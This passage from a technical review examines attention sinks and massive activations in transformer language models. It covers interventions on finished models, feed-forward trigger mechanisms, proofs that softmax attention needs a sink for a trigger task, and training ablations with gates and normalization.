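In the first experiment, the BOS token and the token at position 16 swapped places. The sink ratio is the share of heads that give a position more than 0.3 of their attention on average, so one head can count at both positions. At position 16, which now held the BOS token, the ratio rose from practically zero to 76% in Llama-2-7B, 43% in Llama-3.2-3B and 64% in Mistral-7B. At the first position, which now held an ordinary word, it stayed high in the two Llama models, at 92% and 89%, but fell from 98% to 17% in Mistral. So the BOS token and the first position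 can each produce a sink, and Mistral depends much more on the token.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) had already reported this about Mistral. Without a BOS token, the model's massive activations appear on the first full stop, not the first token. If a BOS token opens the text, they appear there instead, and if it comes after the full stop, they appear on both. The paper also reports that Llama-2 responds to the first position but not to the BOS token, which is hard to reconcile with the 76% that Kiya and colleagues found in the 7B model.

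Ruscio and colleagues dispute the role of the first position, concluding that a sink attaches to a token and not to a position. When they replaced the BOS token in Llama-3.2-1B with a random uncommon token, attention to the first position dropped below 5%. But when they moved the BOS token to position 8 in the same model, the ordinary word left at the front still drew 59%. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this model on sequences of random tokens with no BOS token, and the first token still developed massive activations. In Mistral, Ruscio and colleagues found that the random token drew less than 40% of attention, but the BOS token drew only 27% in the default setting, so this result is not evidence of suppression. On balance, the evidence favours an effect of position in Llama models, though it is somewhat unclear which tokens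 are exempt.

The position index was the next suspect. The models in these tests use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. If $R_m$ is the rotation at position $m$, then

$$(R_mq)\cdot(R_nk)=q\cdot(R_{n-m}k),$$

so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where either of them stands. Rotation alone therefore can't mark a token as the first. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position, and the sink ratio barely moved in four of the five models. They changed only the key, so the result doesn't exclude every influence of RoPE.

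In their third test, they isolated the token at position 16 in the same way as the first token, setting its attention weights so that it attended only to itself in every layer. They did not change the other tokens' attention weights. The table gives the sink ratios for this test and for the rotation test, both without a BOS token.

| Model | First position | First position, key rotation changed | Position 16 | Position 16, attending only to itself |
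|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2% | 91.3% | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4% | 75.5% | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 15.3% | 3.7% | 15.1% |

In four models, isolating an arbitrary word turned it into a strong sink with massive activations. The effect also occurred at positions 8 and 32. Its size varied with the text. Llama-2-7B reached 84% on Wikipedia passages but 56% on school mathematics problems of the same length. Isolating the token in just the first three layers produced 90% to 93% of the full effect, while isolating it in three middle or three late layers did almost nothing. This agrees with the trace, in which an early block creates the spike. Li and colleagues independently ran nearly the same experiment on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the isolated token became a sink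 in both.

Mistral is again the exception. Without the BOS token, only 3.4% of its heads have a sink at the first token, even though the causal mask already isolates that token. Isolating a token is therefore not enough to produce a sink in every model. Mistral also differs from Llama-2 in the order in which the sink and the massive activations appear. When Kiya and colleagues moved Mistral's BOS token to position 16, the sink appeared at an earlier layer than the massive activations, so the massive activations can't have caused it initially.

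An isolated token puts all its attention on itself, and the head outputs a single value vector instead of a mixture. Kiya and colleagues suspected that the lack of mixing mattered more than the attention pattern, and tested this with runs of one repeated token. All the value vectors in such a run are the same, so any weighted average returns that vector even though attention spreads over many positions, for example $0.2v+0.3v+0.5v=v$.

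In Llama-3.2-3B, as in the Llama models described earlier, a run of identical tokens produced massive activations at every position and no sink. When one different token was inserted in second or third place, the copies before it kept their massive activations, and those of the later tokens subsided. With one different token among the first three, the first position's sink ratio was between 68% and 80% in both Llama models and between 42% and 55% in Qwen2-7B. The ratio was only 7% to 16% in Mistral and never exceeded 0.6% in Pythia-1B.

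The two tests gave different results for Pythia. Forced isolation produced a sink in 47% of heads, but an unmixed value vector in a repeated sequence produced practically none, so the explanation is well supported for three of the five models. It is also unclear how much mixing is needed to prevent a spike. In a 64-token sequence where all but one of the tokens are the same, the last token can draw on 63 copies of the same value vector. If its attention is roughly even, that vector makes up more than 98% of the mixture, yet the spike still subsides. Kiya and colleagues treat a value vector as either mixed or unmixed and leave a graded measure to later work. They also leave open whether their explanation covers the sinks that occur naturally on full stops.

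### A gating channel, super neurons and massive weights

Mao and colleagues describe the trigger differently, tracing it to a single channel in the input to the feed-forward block. In Llama-3.2-1B this is channel 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 on the first token and roughly between −0.8 and 1.0 on the other tokens. The first token's other channels all stayed below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block meaningless random vectors, massive activations appeared if they placed the largest value in channel 894, but not if they placed it in channel 0 or 1742. They found such a channel in all six models they examined, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In three of the six, the value has to be strongly negative to trigger massive activations.

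They also prove what happens as the value $x$ in one input channel grows while the others stay fixed. The output of the block approaches

$$x^2\sum_{j:\,g_j>0}g_j\,u_j\,d_j ,$$

where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the two weights that connect the channel to hidden unit $j$, and $d_j$ is the vector that this unit writes to the residual stream. (For a large negative $x$, the sum runs over units with $g_j<0$.) In Llama-3.2-1B, one unit accounts for 99.98% of the total when one squares and adds the coefficients. The vector that it writes already has the shape of a massive activation, with a few enormous entries.

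Mao and colleagues present this as a correction to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whose derivation treats SiLU as leaving its input unchanged. They compared SiLU's inputs and outputs on the first token and found that assumption approximately true only for Llama-2-7B, where the cosine similarity was 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.23. The objection holds for the block as a whole, but it may barely weaken the quadratic account. The similarity can be low because SiLU pushes many units with negative inputs close to zero. If the few units that create the spike have large positive inputs, SiLU leaves those nearly unchanged, and the output still grows quadratically. The two accounts then differ mainly in whether the trigger is a direction or a single channel, and they coincide where the direction lies mostly along that channel.

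An experiment by Mao and colleagues gives a stronger reason to doubt that one channel controls everything. They overwrote channel 894 on the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured attention in the next layer. The first token received 89% of the attention at the channel's natural value and about 89% when they set the channel to zero, a value at which other tokens do not spike. Its share dropped to 46% only when they set the channel to −7.5 or below, and at −25 the massive activations were gone. A strongly negative value can therefore shut the sink down, but the sink doesn't need a high value, so other parts of the first token's vector must be able to sustain it. Some of the remaining 46% may not reflect a sink, because the measure includes the first token's attention to itself. Evenly spread attention would give the first token 29% in a ten-token sentence.

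Li and colleagues start at an earlier step, the averaging of value vectors. The average of 16 independent vectors has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single one. The first token's output isn't an average, so it should vary more from text to text than the outputs of later tokens, and measurements on random tokens in Llama-2-7B confirm this. But a feed-forward block handles one vector at a time and can't respond to variation between texts. Because that variation is exactly zero when the BOS token comes first, the team left BOS out of the measurement, but the sink still forms in that case.

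Their second experiment points to something that a block can respond to. They took a token's attention output $o$ and multiplied its distance from the average output $\mu$ by a factor $\lambda$:

$$o'=\mu+\lambda\,(o-\mu).$$

As $\lambda$ increased, an arbitrary token became a sink. Multiplying the whole of $o$ by the same factor did not have this effect. An output unusually far from the average therefore seems to cause the sink, and an unmixed value vector is a natural way to get such an output. If so, Li and colleagues and Kiya and colleagues describe the same cause.

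Li and colleagues then traced the first token into the feed-forward block and found what they call super neurons, hidden units with exceptionally large weights. In Llama-2-7B, unit 7890 responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others, and it writes mostly to a few channels, including 2533. Mao and colleagues started from the input channel and found two dominant units in the same model, including unit 7890. Because the teams used different methods, their agreement is good evidence that they found a real part of the mechanism. Their accounts still differ on how the first token's vector comes to match these units, and Mistral and Pythia behave differently at that step.

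Oh and colleagues had studied the same block through its weights. They define massive weights as the incoming weights of the hidden units that respond most strongly to the BOS token. In Llama-3-8B, the massive weights of the top five units make up about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. The block is in the second of that model's 32 layers, and in the sixth of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. Mixtral-8x7B sends each token to two of eight alternative feed-forward blocks per layer. In the layer where the spike arises, it routes the BOS token almost entirely to one of them.

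When Oh and colleagues zeroed the massive weights, which are the incoming weights of the top five units, average perplexity on three collections of text rose from 8.2 to 123 in Llama-3-8B and from 5.4 to over 7,700 in Llama-3-70B. When they kept only those weights and zeroed the rest of the two matrices containing them, perplexity rose only to 21 in the 8B model and 6.9 in the 70B model, although the larger model's average score on five standard tests fell from 80% to 59%. In Gemma-2 models, by contrast, zeroing both matrices completely in the corresponding layer caused no noticeable loss. Gemma-2 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Oh and colleagues saw no attention sinks in it.

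Tracing explains fairly well how a spike and a sink arise in a finished Llama model, and the zeroing experiment shows that later layers depend on the block that creates them. The experiment can't show whether the model needed to develop this dependence. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain why training turns a particular channel into the trigger. Judging by Gemma-2, a capable model can probably work without this mechanism, but Gemma-2 differs from Llama in data and training as well as normalization.

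## Proofs about softmax attention

Tracing a trained model shows how it forms a sink. It doesn't show whether the sink was necessary, which a proof can establish if the model and the task are simple enough to define exactly. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Yuval Ran-Milo proves that a sink is necessary for a task in which a model must act at one token and do nothing at the others.

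### The trigger task

Every input begins with a BOS token. One of the remaining tokens, at a random position $j$, is a trigger, and the rest are ordinary. Each token is a vector in which three entries mark its type and at least two more hold random content from a continuous distribution. The BOS token has no content. At position $i$ the model must output

$$y_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j}x_k & \text{if } i=j,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

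If the trigger comes fourth, for example, the model has to output the average of tokens 2, 3 and 4 at that position and zero everywhere else. Some heads in language models behave roughly like this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes one in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the BOS token.

The proofs use attention-only models with one head per layer and no residual connections, normalization or feed-forward blocks. Ran-Milo defines the loss as the largest distance between output and target across all positions of all possible inputs.

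The first theorem concerns a single softmax layer. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a loss $\eta>0$ such that every layer with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$a_{i1}\ge 1-\epsilon\quad\text{for every position } i\ne j$$

on a share of at least $1-\delta$ of inputs. In other words, a layer that solves the task well enough must put nearly all its attention on the BOS token wherever there is no trigger. The second theorem covers models with $D$ layers and is much weaker. It guarantees such a weight in at least one layer, for at least one token that is neither the BOS token nor the trigger.

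According to the third theorem, a single layer of ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without a sink. Its weights are

$$a_{ik}=\frac{\max(0,\;q_i\cdot k_k)}{i-1}\qquad(i\ge2),$$

and they don't have to sum to one. The proof gives ordinary tokens a query of zero, so all their weights are zero and so is their output. The trigger's query scores 1 with every token except the BOS token, which gives each of those tokens a weight of $1/(j-1)$ and produces exactly the required average.

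### Why a softmax layer cannot avoid the sink

The first theorem's proof turns on the fact that a layer uses the same value matrix at every position. Let $Vx$ be what a token $x$ contributes to the output when it receives all the attention, and suppose that the loss is at most $\eta$. The BOS token can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its own contribution is no longer than $\eta$. An ordinary token in second position can attend only to the BOS token and itself, and must also output zero. Its weight on itself times $Vx$ is therefore no longer than $2\eta$. Adding tokens to a text can only lower the weights of those already there, and Ran-Milo uses this to show that whenever one ordinary token gives another a weight of $a$,

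$$\lVert a\,Vx\rVert\le4\eta .$$

Now suppose there is no sink, so that on a fixed share of inputs some ordinary token gives the BOS token less than $1-\epsilon$ of its attention. Another token must then receive at least a fixed weight $\gamma$, and the length of its contribution can be at most $4\eta/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, for example, the limit is 0.04. As the loss approaches zero, the value matrix must map these tokens ever closer to zero.

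At the trigger, however, the correct output depends on their content. Because content varies continuously, the crushed tokens must include two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in a single content entry by an amount that doesn't shrink with the loss. If each is placed between the BOS token and the same trigger $t$, the correct outputs are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by $(z-z')/2$. But the BOS token and the crushed token contribute almost nothing, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of $Vt$, and so is their difference. Since there are at least two content entries, $z$ and $z'$ can be chosen to differ in an entry for which no multiple of $Vt$ is close to the required difference. At least one of the two outputs must then be wrong by a fixed amount, which contradicts the small loss.

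This argument covers the tokens before the trigger. For tokens after the trigger, the proof first shows that the trigger's contribution can't be small, because a trigger that directly follows the BOS token has to reproduce itself. Later tokens have to output zero, so they can give the trigger very little attention, at most about 4% if the loss is 0.01. Moving the trigger to the end of the text then reduces this case to the first.

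The proof needs only two properties of softmax: the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, and adding a token never raises the weights of the others. Ran-Milo notes that the theorem holds for any attention mechanism with both properties. It doesn't apply to Miller's modified softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator, because those weights can sum to nearly zero.

### Deeper models

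The theorem for deeper models uses only the second position, where a token can attend only to the BOS token and itself. If the token keeps a weight of at least $\epsilon$ on itself in every layer, at least $\epsilon^D$ of its contribution survives to the output. To reach a contradiction, the proof needs a loss well below $\epsilon^D$. With 32 layers and $\epsilon=0.05$, $\epsilon^D$ is about $2\times10^{-42}$, a loss no trained model could reach. A better proof might allow a larger loss, but the theorem would still guarantee only one large weight at one position, in a layer that may change from input to input, whereas a sink in a language model receives attention from many positions at once.

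Experiments on small models showed more than this theorem guarantees. Ran-Milo trained the models on 16-token inputs until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. Across 1,000 test inputs with the trigger in eighth position, the single-layer softmax model gave nearly all its attention to the BOS token at every position except the trigger, with almost no variation between inputs. The same model with ReLU attention was about as accurate but gave the BOS token almost no attention.

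Models with several heads and residual connections followed the same pattern. In a two-layer softmax model, both heads in each layer had strong sinks. A four-layer model had at least one strong sink in every layer, but it also had a head that put almost no attention on the BOS token. No head in the ReLU versions had a sink. The evidence for these deeper models comes from attention maps for single test inputs.

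### How large the score gap must be

The theorems call for a weight close to 1, and with softmax this gets harder as the text gets longer. If the sink's score exceeds those of $m$ equal competitors by $g$, its weight is

$$w=\frac{e^g}{e^g+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\ln\frac{m\,w}{1-w}.$$

For the sink to take 95% of the weight against 1,000 competitors, the gap must be $\ln(19{,}000)$, or about 9.9. Every tenfold increase in the number of competitors adds 2.3, so a million competitors require a gap of about 16.8. If the gap stayed at 9.9, the sink would get less than 2% of the weight against a million competitors.

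Whether a head can produce such a gap depends on the size of its queries and keys. If their entries typically have a size of 1, a vector with $d$ entries has a length of about $\sqrt d$. Attention divides scores by $\sqrt d$, so the highest possible score is also about $\sqrt d$. Against 1,000 competitors that score zero, a head of width 64 could reach a gap of 8 and give the sink 75% of the weight, while a head of width 128 could reach 11.3 and give it 99%. These are not hard limits, because trained models can have larger entries. Still, the arithmetic fits the finding by Sun, Canziani and colleagues that the dimension of the attention space is one of the main drivers of sinks.

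In Llama-3-8B, the gap comes from direction, not length. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is much shorter than the average key, which by itself would bring its scores closer to zero. Its scores are still high because other tokens' queries point in nearly the same direction as the key.

### What happens when all tokens are identical

A score gap requires the sink's key to differ from the other keys, which it doesn't when a text repeats a single token. Gu and colleagues prove that in Mistral-7B and two Llama models, all tokens in such a text must have identical internal vectors. As described earlier, the sink ratio on these texts is zero in all three models.

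With rotary embeddings, position affects only the attention scores, so all copies of a token enter the first layer as the same vector and have the same value vector. Softmax weights sum to one, which means that a head returns this shared value vector however it distributes its attention. The feed-forward block then receives the same input at every position and returns the same output. Since the copies leave the first layer identical, the argument applies again to the second layer, and so on:

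$$h^{\ell}_1=h^{\ell}_2=\dots=h^{\ell}_T\quad\text{for every layer }\ell .$$

If the first token has massive activations, all the copies must have them too. The proof depends on normalized weights because, without a fixed sum, a head's output could grow with the number of copies it attends to, and the copies would no longer stay identical.

How the attention spreads out depends on how the model encodes position. With no position encoding at all, each of $t$ tokens gets exactly $1/t$ of the weight. ALiBi, a scheme that lowers scores in proportion to distance, gives the first token the least. For rotary embeddings, Gu and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the weight of any one token,

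$$a_{tk}\le\frac{e^{2\xi}}{e^{2\xi}+t-1},$$

where $\xi$ is the largest score that the lengths of the query and key allow. This is the formula for the score gap again, with $2\xi$ as the widest possible gap. The limit does fall to zero as the text grows, but slowly. If $\xi$ is 5, it is still 99.7% at 64 tokens and drops below the usual threshold of 0.3 only after about 51,000. The proof that the vectors are identical is exact, but the zero sink ratios at 64 tokens are a measured result that this limit doesn't explain.

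GPT2-XL keeps its sink on repeated tokens because of its learned position vectors. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first position's vector with a later position's, the sink ratio fell from 62% to between 0.2% and 11%. When they swapped the two vectors, the sink moved to the later position, with a ratio between 50% and 58%. In this model, the first position's vector serves as a BOS marker.

The repeated-token result also shows a limit of the sink ratio. Because all the value vectors are the same, a head that spreads its attention evenly can have a sink ratio of zero and still produce the same output as a head that puts all its attention on the first token.

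### Limits on mixing between tokens

None of these theorems explains why sinks and massive activations so often occur together. Ran-Milo's models have no residual stream in which a massive activation could build up. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), offers a theory in which both patterns limit mixing, the transfer of information between tokens. Too much mixing could make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart, which is also the concern in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

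In the ICML theory, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. If a token gives 95% of its attention to a sink, all the other tokens together can supply only 5% of what it receives. But the token also receives 95% of the sink's value vector, and if that vector were of ordinary size and varied with the text, the sink would mix in more than it kept out. Massive activations can prevent this because they leave the normalized copy of the sink token almost constant, as the tracing studies found, so training can settle on a small value vector for it.

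This account implies that a sink with no value vector wouldn't need massive activations. The ICML paper supports this with an intervention in which the researchers suppressed massive activations entirely, then removed the sink token's value vector, which brought the attention sinks back. The paper also uses the theory to explain why gates, extra normalization layers and learned key and value biases can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. On this view, sinks and massive activations are separate parts of one solution, and a design change can take over the role of massive activations while leaving sinks in place.

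### From the theorems to language models

Ran-Milo concludes that in tasks of this kind sinks are "not an optimization artifact but a structural necessity". The proof holds however the layer is trained, which rules out an optimization artifact, but the sink is necessary only under softmax. It arises because softmax weights can't all be zero, while the task requires the layer to stay ready to collect content yet usually output nothing. The sink's origin is architectural, because switching to ReLU removes it. But a softmax layer can't do the task without the sink, which is evidence that it has a function. The theorems therefore support both the architectural and the functional view, and they also show that the sink is replaceable for this task.

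A related experiment by Fesser and colleagues shows that such a sink also affects the model's output. In their small trained model, tokens that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on the sink, compared with 1.2% for tokens that needed one. Cutting off attention to the sink raised the mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.144, and replacing the sink's value vector with another token's raised it to 0.500.

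Most language models use softmax, as the first theorem assumes, but they differ from its setting in several other ways. The absence of feed-forward blocks matters most, because such a block can do the sink's job. Suppose that a softmax head always averages every token except the BOS token and writes the result to spare channels of the residual stream. If $o$ is the value in one of these channels, the feed-forward block can add

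$$-\text{ReLU}(o-Mt)+\text{ReLU}(-o-Mt),$$

where $t$ is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and $M$ is larger than any value that $o$ can take. On an ordinary token the expression equals $-o$ and erases the average. On the trigger it is zero, and the average stays. Normalization aside, this layer solves the task with softmax attention and almost no weight on the BOS token. So the theorem is about attention blocks on their own and can't be extended to complete transformer layers.

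Sinks are therefore not strictly necessary in a language model, even one that uses softmax. Consistent with this, Oh and colleagues saw no sinks in Gemma-2, which also uses softmax. Sinks may simply take fewer resources than the construction, which uses two hidden units for every channel it has to erase, whereas a sink needs only one token that is already there. Ran-Milo warns that penalizing attention to the BOS token may make a model recreate the sink at another position, head or layer. The construction suggests that a full transformer could instead use its feed-forward blocks to do what the sink did.

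The strict loss is probably less of a problem. Language models train on average loss, which allows occasional large errors, and a head need not output exactly zero. Fesser and colleagues varied their task and found that sinks also formed when the target for flagged tokens was a weakened copy of the input instead of zero, though stronger suppression produced stronger sinks. Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens required a no-op, but they eventually appeared even when only a tenth did.

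Assuming a fixed BOS marker, as the theorem does, is a bigger simplification than it looks. Without the marker, a single attention layer couldn't solve the task, because the first token would be an ordinary one that attends only to itself and has to output zero whatever its content. The value matrix would then have to map every ordinary token to zero. Yet most of the models that Kiya and colleagues tested form sinks on ordinary first words. As tracing showed, the early layers of Llama models have to build something close to a fixed marker from almost any first token.

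It is also uncertain how many heads in real models have to do something like the trigger task. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vectors of sink tokens, although small, point away from those of meaningful tokens, and that shrinking them further steadily raised perplexity. The paper concludes that sinks actively suppress information and are not just passive places to put attention.

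However, this finding is compatible with a no-op. If a sink takes 95% of the weight and the other tokens' value vectors average to a vector of length 1, those tokens add a vector of length 0.05 to the output. A sink value vector of length 0.053 in the opposite direction would cancel it exactly. Fesser and colleagues allow for such cancellation in their proof but note that it has to work for every token that uses the sink. This would be possible, at least roughly, if the other value vectors shared a direction. Shrinking the sink's value vector would then leave some of their contribution uncancelled, which would explain the rise in perplexity.

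Attention sinks in DeepSeek-V4 are harder to explain by the need for a no-op alone. Like gpt-oss, the model gives each head a learned sink parameter that can absorb attention. This removes the theorem's constraint that attention to real tokens must add up to a fixed total, but according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can still receive substantial attention. Either training doesn't make full use of the parameter, or the first token does something that a parameter without a value vector can't, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect of gpt-oss.

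## Training runs that change attention or normalization

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single change by training a model from scratch twice, changing one component the second time and keeping everything else the same. They then compare the two models' loss (the logarithm of perplexity), sink ratio and largest activation. Such runs test whether a pattern has an architectural origin and whether it is replaceable, at least for predicting text. DeepSeek-V4 and gpt-oss have a learned sink parameter, but comparing them with conventional models can't isolate its effect.

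Two sets of runs cover most of the relevant design choices. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models on 5 billion tokens each. These models have 10 layers, 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding the vocabulary tables, and the baseline has a sink ratio of 18.2% and a loss of 3.73. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Their baseline has a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. Gu's models are small enough to make testing many designs practical, but the larger models are closer to those in use. Sink ratios are comparable only within each set because the two teams count sinks differently.

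### Position encoding and the place of normalization

Gu and colleagues tested whether the sink, which usually sits at the first position, depends on how a model encodes position, and sinks formed under all six schemes they tried. The ratio was 18.2% with rotary embeddings, 20.8% with ALiBi and 20.4% with no position encoding. It was about 33% when the model added a fixed or learned position vector to each input token. The sixth scheme, which adds a distance-dependent term to each attention score, gave 35.5%, but that model trained badly, with a loss of 5.45 compared with 3.71 to 3.81 for the others.

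The run without position encoding is the most informative, because only the causal mask distinguishes the first position in that run. Its result agrees with the tests on finished models, where changing the rotation of the first token's key barely affected the sink. Position vectors may raise the ratio because they mark the first token directly, as they do in GPT2-XL.

The team also trained a post-norm model, in which each block adds its output to the residual stream and the model then normalizes the sum, so an enormous value can't survive from one block to the next. The sink ratio fell only to 13.5%, so sinks don't depend on the pre-norm design. Massive activations still formed in the sum, but normalization then removed them. The pre-norm design therefore explains why massive activations persist through the middle layers of most language models, but not why they form.

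### Attention without a fixed total

To test whether the fixed total of softmax weights causes sinks, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, which computes each weight separately:

$$a_{ij}=\sigma(s_{ij}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and a head can give all tokens a weight close to zero.

The usual sink ratio makes no sense for such a head because its weights have no fixed total, so the team used a proxy. They divided each weight by the sum of the weights for that token before applying the 0.3 threshold. The proxy can indicate a sink where there is hardly any attention. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.004 and nine others 0.0001 each, the first token's share is 82%, although the head outputs almost nothing. Because the proxy tends to overcount sinks, a value near zero is good evidence that there are none.

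| Weight function | Weights divided by their sum | Sink ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | no | 0.4% (proxy) | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | no | 0.8% (proxy) | 3.69 |

ELU plus one, like the sigmoid, always gives positive values. The two sigmoid runs are the cleanest comparison in the set because they differ only in whether the attention weights are divided by their sum, which fixes their total. The model with this division has more sinks than the softmax baseline, while the other has almost none. Massive activations also disappeared from the models without a fixed total. The fixed total is therefore responsible for both effects, rather than the exponential in softmax.

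Gu and colleagues also trained models without the fixed total in which attention weights could be negative. These models had no sinks either, but their losses were higher, between 3.85 and 3.99.

The team repeated the sigmoid comparison with models of 1 billion parameters. The sink ratio fell from 45.11% with softmax to a proxy value of 2.46% with sigmoid, and the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10, which raises perplexity by about 3%. Sigmoid attention had been slightly better in the small models, so it is unclear whether it has a disadvantage that grows with size. It has a known difficulty at the start of training, when scores are close to zero and every sigmoid weight is about one half. At the 2,000th token, a head then outputs about 1,000 times the average value vector. Qiu, Huang and colleagues connect these large early outputs with the instability that others have reported for sigmoid attention.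 Gu and colleagues saw no instability when they fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter model.

### Ablations at seven billion parameters

Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the feed-forward blocks, the normalization and the attention heads of their larger model. The table gives their main results.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
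| Feed-forward block with GELU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Feed-forward block made linear | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| State-dependent gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| State-dependent gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
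| One state-dependent gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Gate set by position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Gate set by the token's input vector | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Tracing showed that in finished Llama models, a single feed-forward block creates the spike by roughly squaring the component of the token's vector along one direction. A linear block can't square its input, yet the spike still reached 688 in a model trained with linear blocks and 637 in one trained with no feed-forward blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the values in these models build up over several layers. The Llama mechanism is thus an efficient way to produce massive activations, but models can learn another when it is unavailable.

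Sandwich normalization applies RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any one block can contribute. This lowered the largest activation by 86%, to 520, and left the sink ratio almost unchanged. That value would still count as massive under the looser criterion in the usual definition, a magnitude above 100. The variant with query-key normalization, which normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side of attention, lowered the largest activation to 92.

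DynamicTanh removes vector-wide normalization altogether. It transforms each channel on its own,

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta ,$$

with learned $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Unlike with RMSNorm, a channel holding 0.2 comes out the same whether its neighbour holds 1 or 3,000, so a spike can't turn the first token's vector into a nearly constant one. Massive activations mostly disappeared from this model, but its sink ratio rose to 61%. Attention still went to the first token, so the model must mark that token in some other way. Massive activations are one way of building a sink, and a sink can form without them.

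Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with gates, which multiply a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and varied what that number could depend on. When each head or channel had its own gate, set by the token's current vector in the residual stream, sinks and massive activations both shrank by more than 85%, and perplexity stayed within 0.1 of the baseline. Fixed gates and gates set by position left most sinks in place. A gate set by the token's input vector varies from word to word but doesn't take context into account, and it still left a sink ratio of 31%. The function of sinks therefore seems to depend on context, and the researchers conclude that sinks work as implicit gates.

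Normalization changes reduce massive activations by 86% to 98% but leave the sinks in place, so sinks can persist when massive activations are much smaller. A state-dependent gate for each head removes nearly all of both. The team found few sinks alongside even larger activations only when it changed the lengths of text used in training.

Widening each head's queries and keys from 8 channels to 128 also raised the sink ratio at every step, from 4.1% to 46.0%. This fits the earlier estimate of how large a score gap a head can produce. With 8 channels of typical size, the gap is at most about 2.8, which would give a sink less than 2% of the weight against 1,000 competitors. Narrow heads also make a weaker model, with a perplexity of 11.3 at width 8. To control for this, the team kept the total width at 4,096 and varied the number of heads. The sink ratio was 11.0% and perplexity 10.7 with 512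 heads of width 8, compared with 52.1% and 10.1 with 16 heads of width 256.

### How a bias, a learned term or a gate does the sink's work

A sink whose value vector is zero scales the head's output. If the first token takes a share $a_{i1}$ of the attention and contributes nothing, the output for token $i$ is

$$o_i=(1-a_{i1})\,\bar o_i ,$$

where $\bar o_i$ is the ordinary softmax average over the remaining tokens. Three common substitutes produce the same kind of factor without using a token from the text. Write $Z_i=\sum_j\exp(s_{ij})$ for the sum over real tokens, and let $\bar o_i$ now be the softmax average over all of them.

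A key bias is an extra key $k^*$ that the model learns as a parameter and pairs with a value vector of zero. It adds a term to the softmax denominator and nothing to the numerator:

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_j\exp(s_{ij})\,v_j}{\exp(q_i\cdot k^*/\sqrt d)+Z_i}=\sigma\!\left(\ln Z_i-\frac{q_i\cdot k^*}{\sqrt d}\right)\bar o_i .$$

A learned sink term, like the one in gpt-oss, replaces the query-dependent score with a single number $b$ for each head:

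$$o_i=\frac{\sum_j\exp(s_{ij})\,v_j}{e^{b}+Z_i}=\sigma(\ln Z_i-b)\,\bar o_i .$$

Setting $b=0$ gives Miller's softmax with 1 added to the denominator. An output gate leaves the softmax alone and multiplies its result by a factor that depends on the token's normalized vector $x_i$:

$$o_i=\sigma(w\cdot x_i)\,\bar o_i .$$

With $b=5$, a head whose four keys all score 0 outputs 2.6% of the average of their values. If one key scores 9 instead, the head outputs 98% of that key's value. The four-key head with a natural sink gives nearly the same figures.

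The three substitutes for a sink differ in what can suppress a head's output. With a learned term in the softmax denominator, the output shrinks only when all real tokens have low scores. With a key bias, the suppression can also depend on the direction of the query. An output gate doesn't depend on the scores, so a head can match a token strongly and still add nothing. None of them can replace a sink that broadcasts a constant vector, because none has a value vector.

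Gu and colleagues tested the key bias. In the model with one, 73% of heads had their sink on the bias and none on the first token. Its loss was 3.72, against 3.73 for the baseline. A bias with its own learned value vector did about as well, as did an extra learned token in front of every text. A bias on the values alone made no important difference, with a sink ratio of 17.5%. So the models needed a sink, but it didn't have to be a token.

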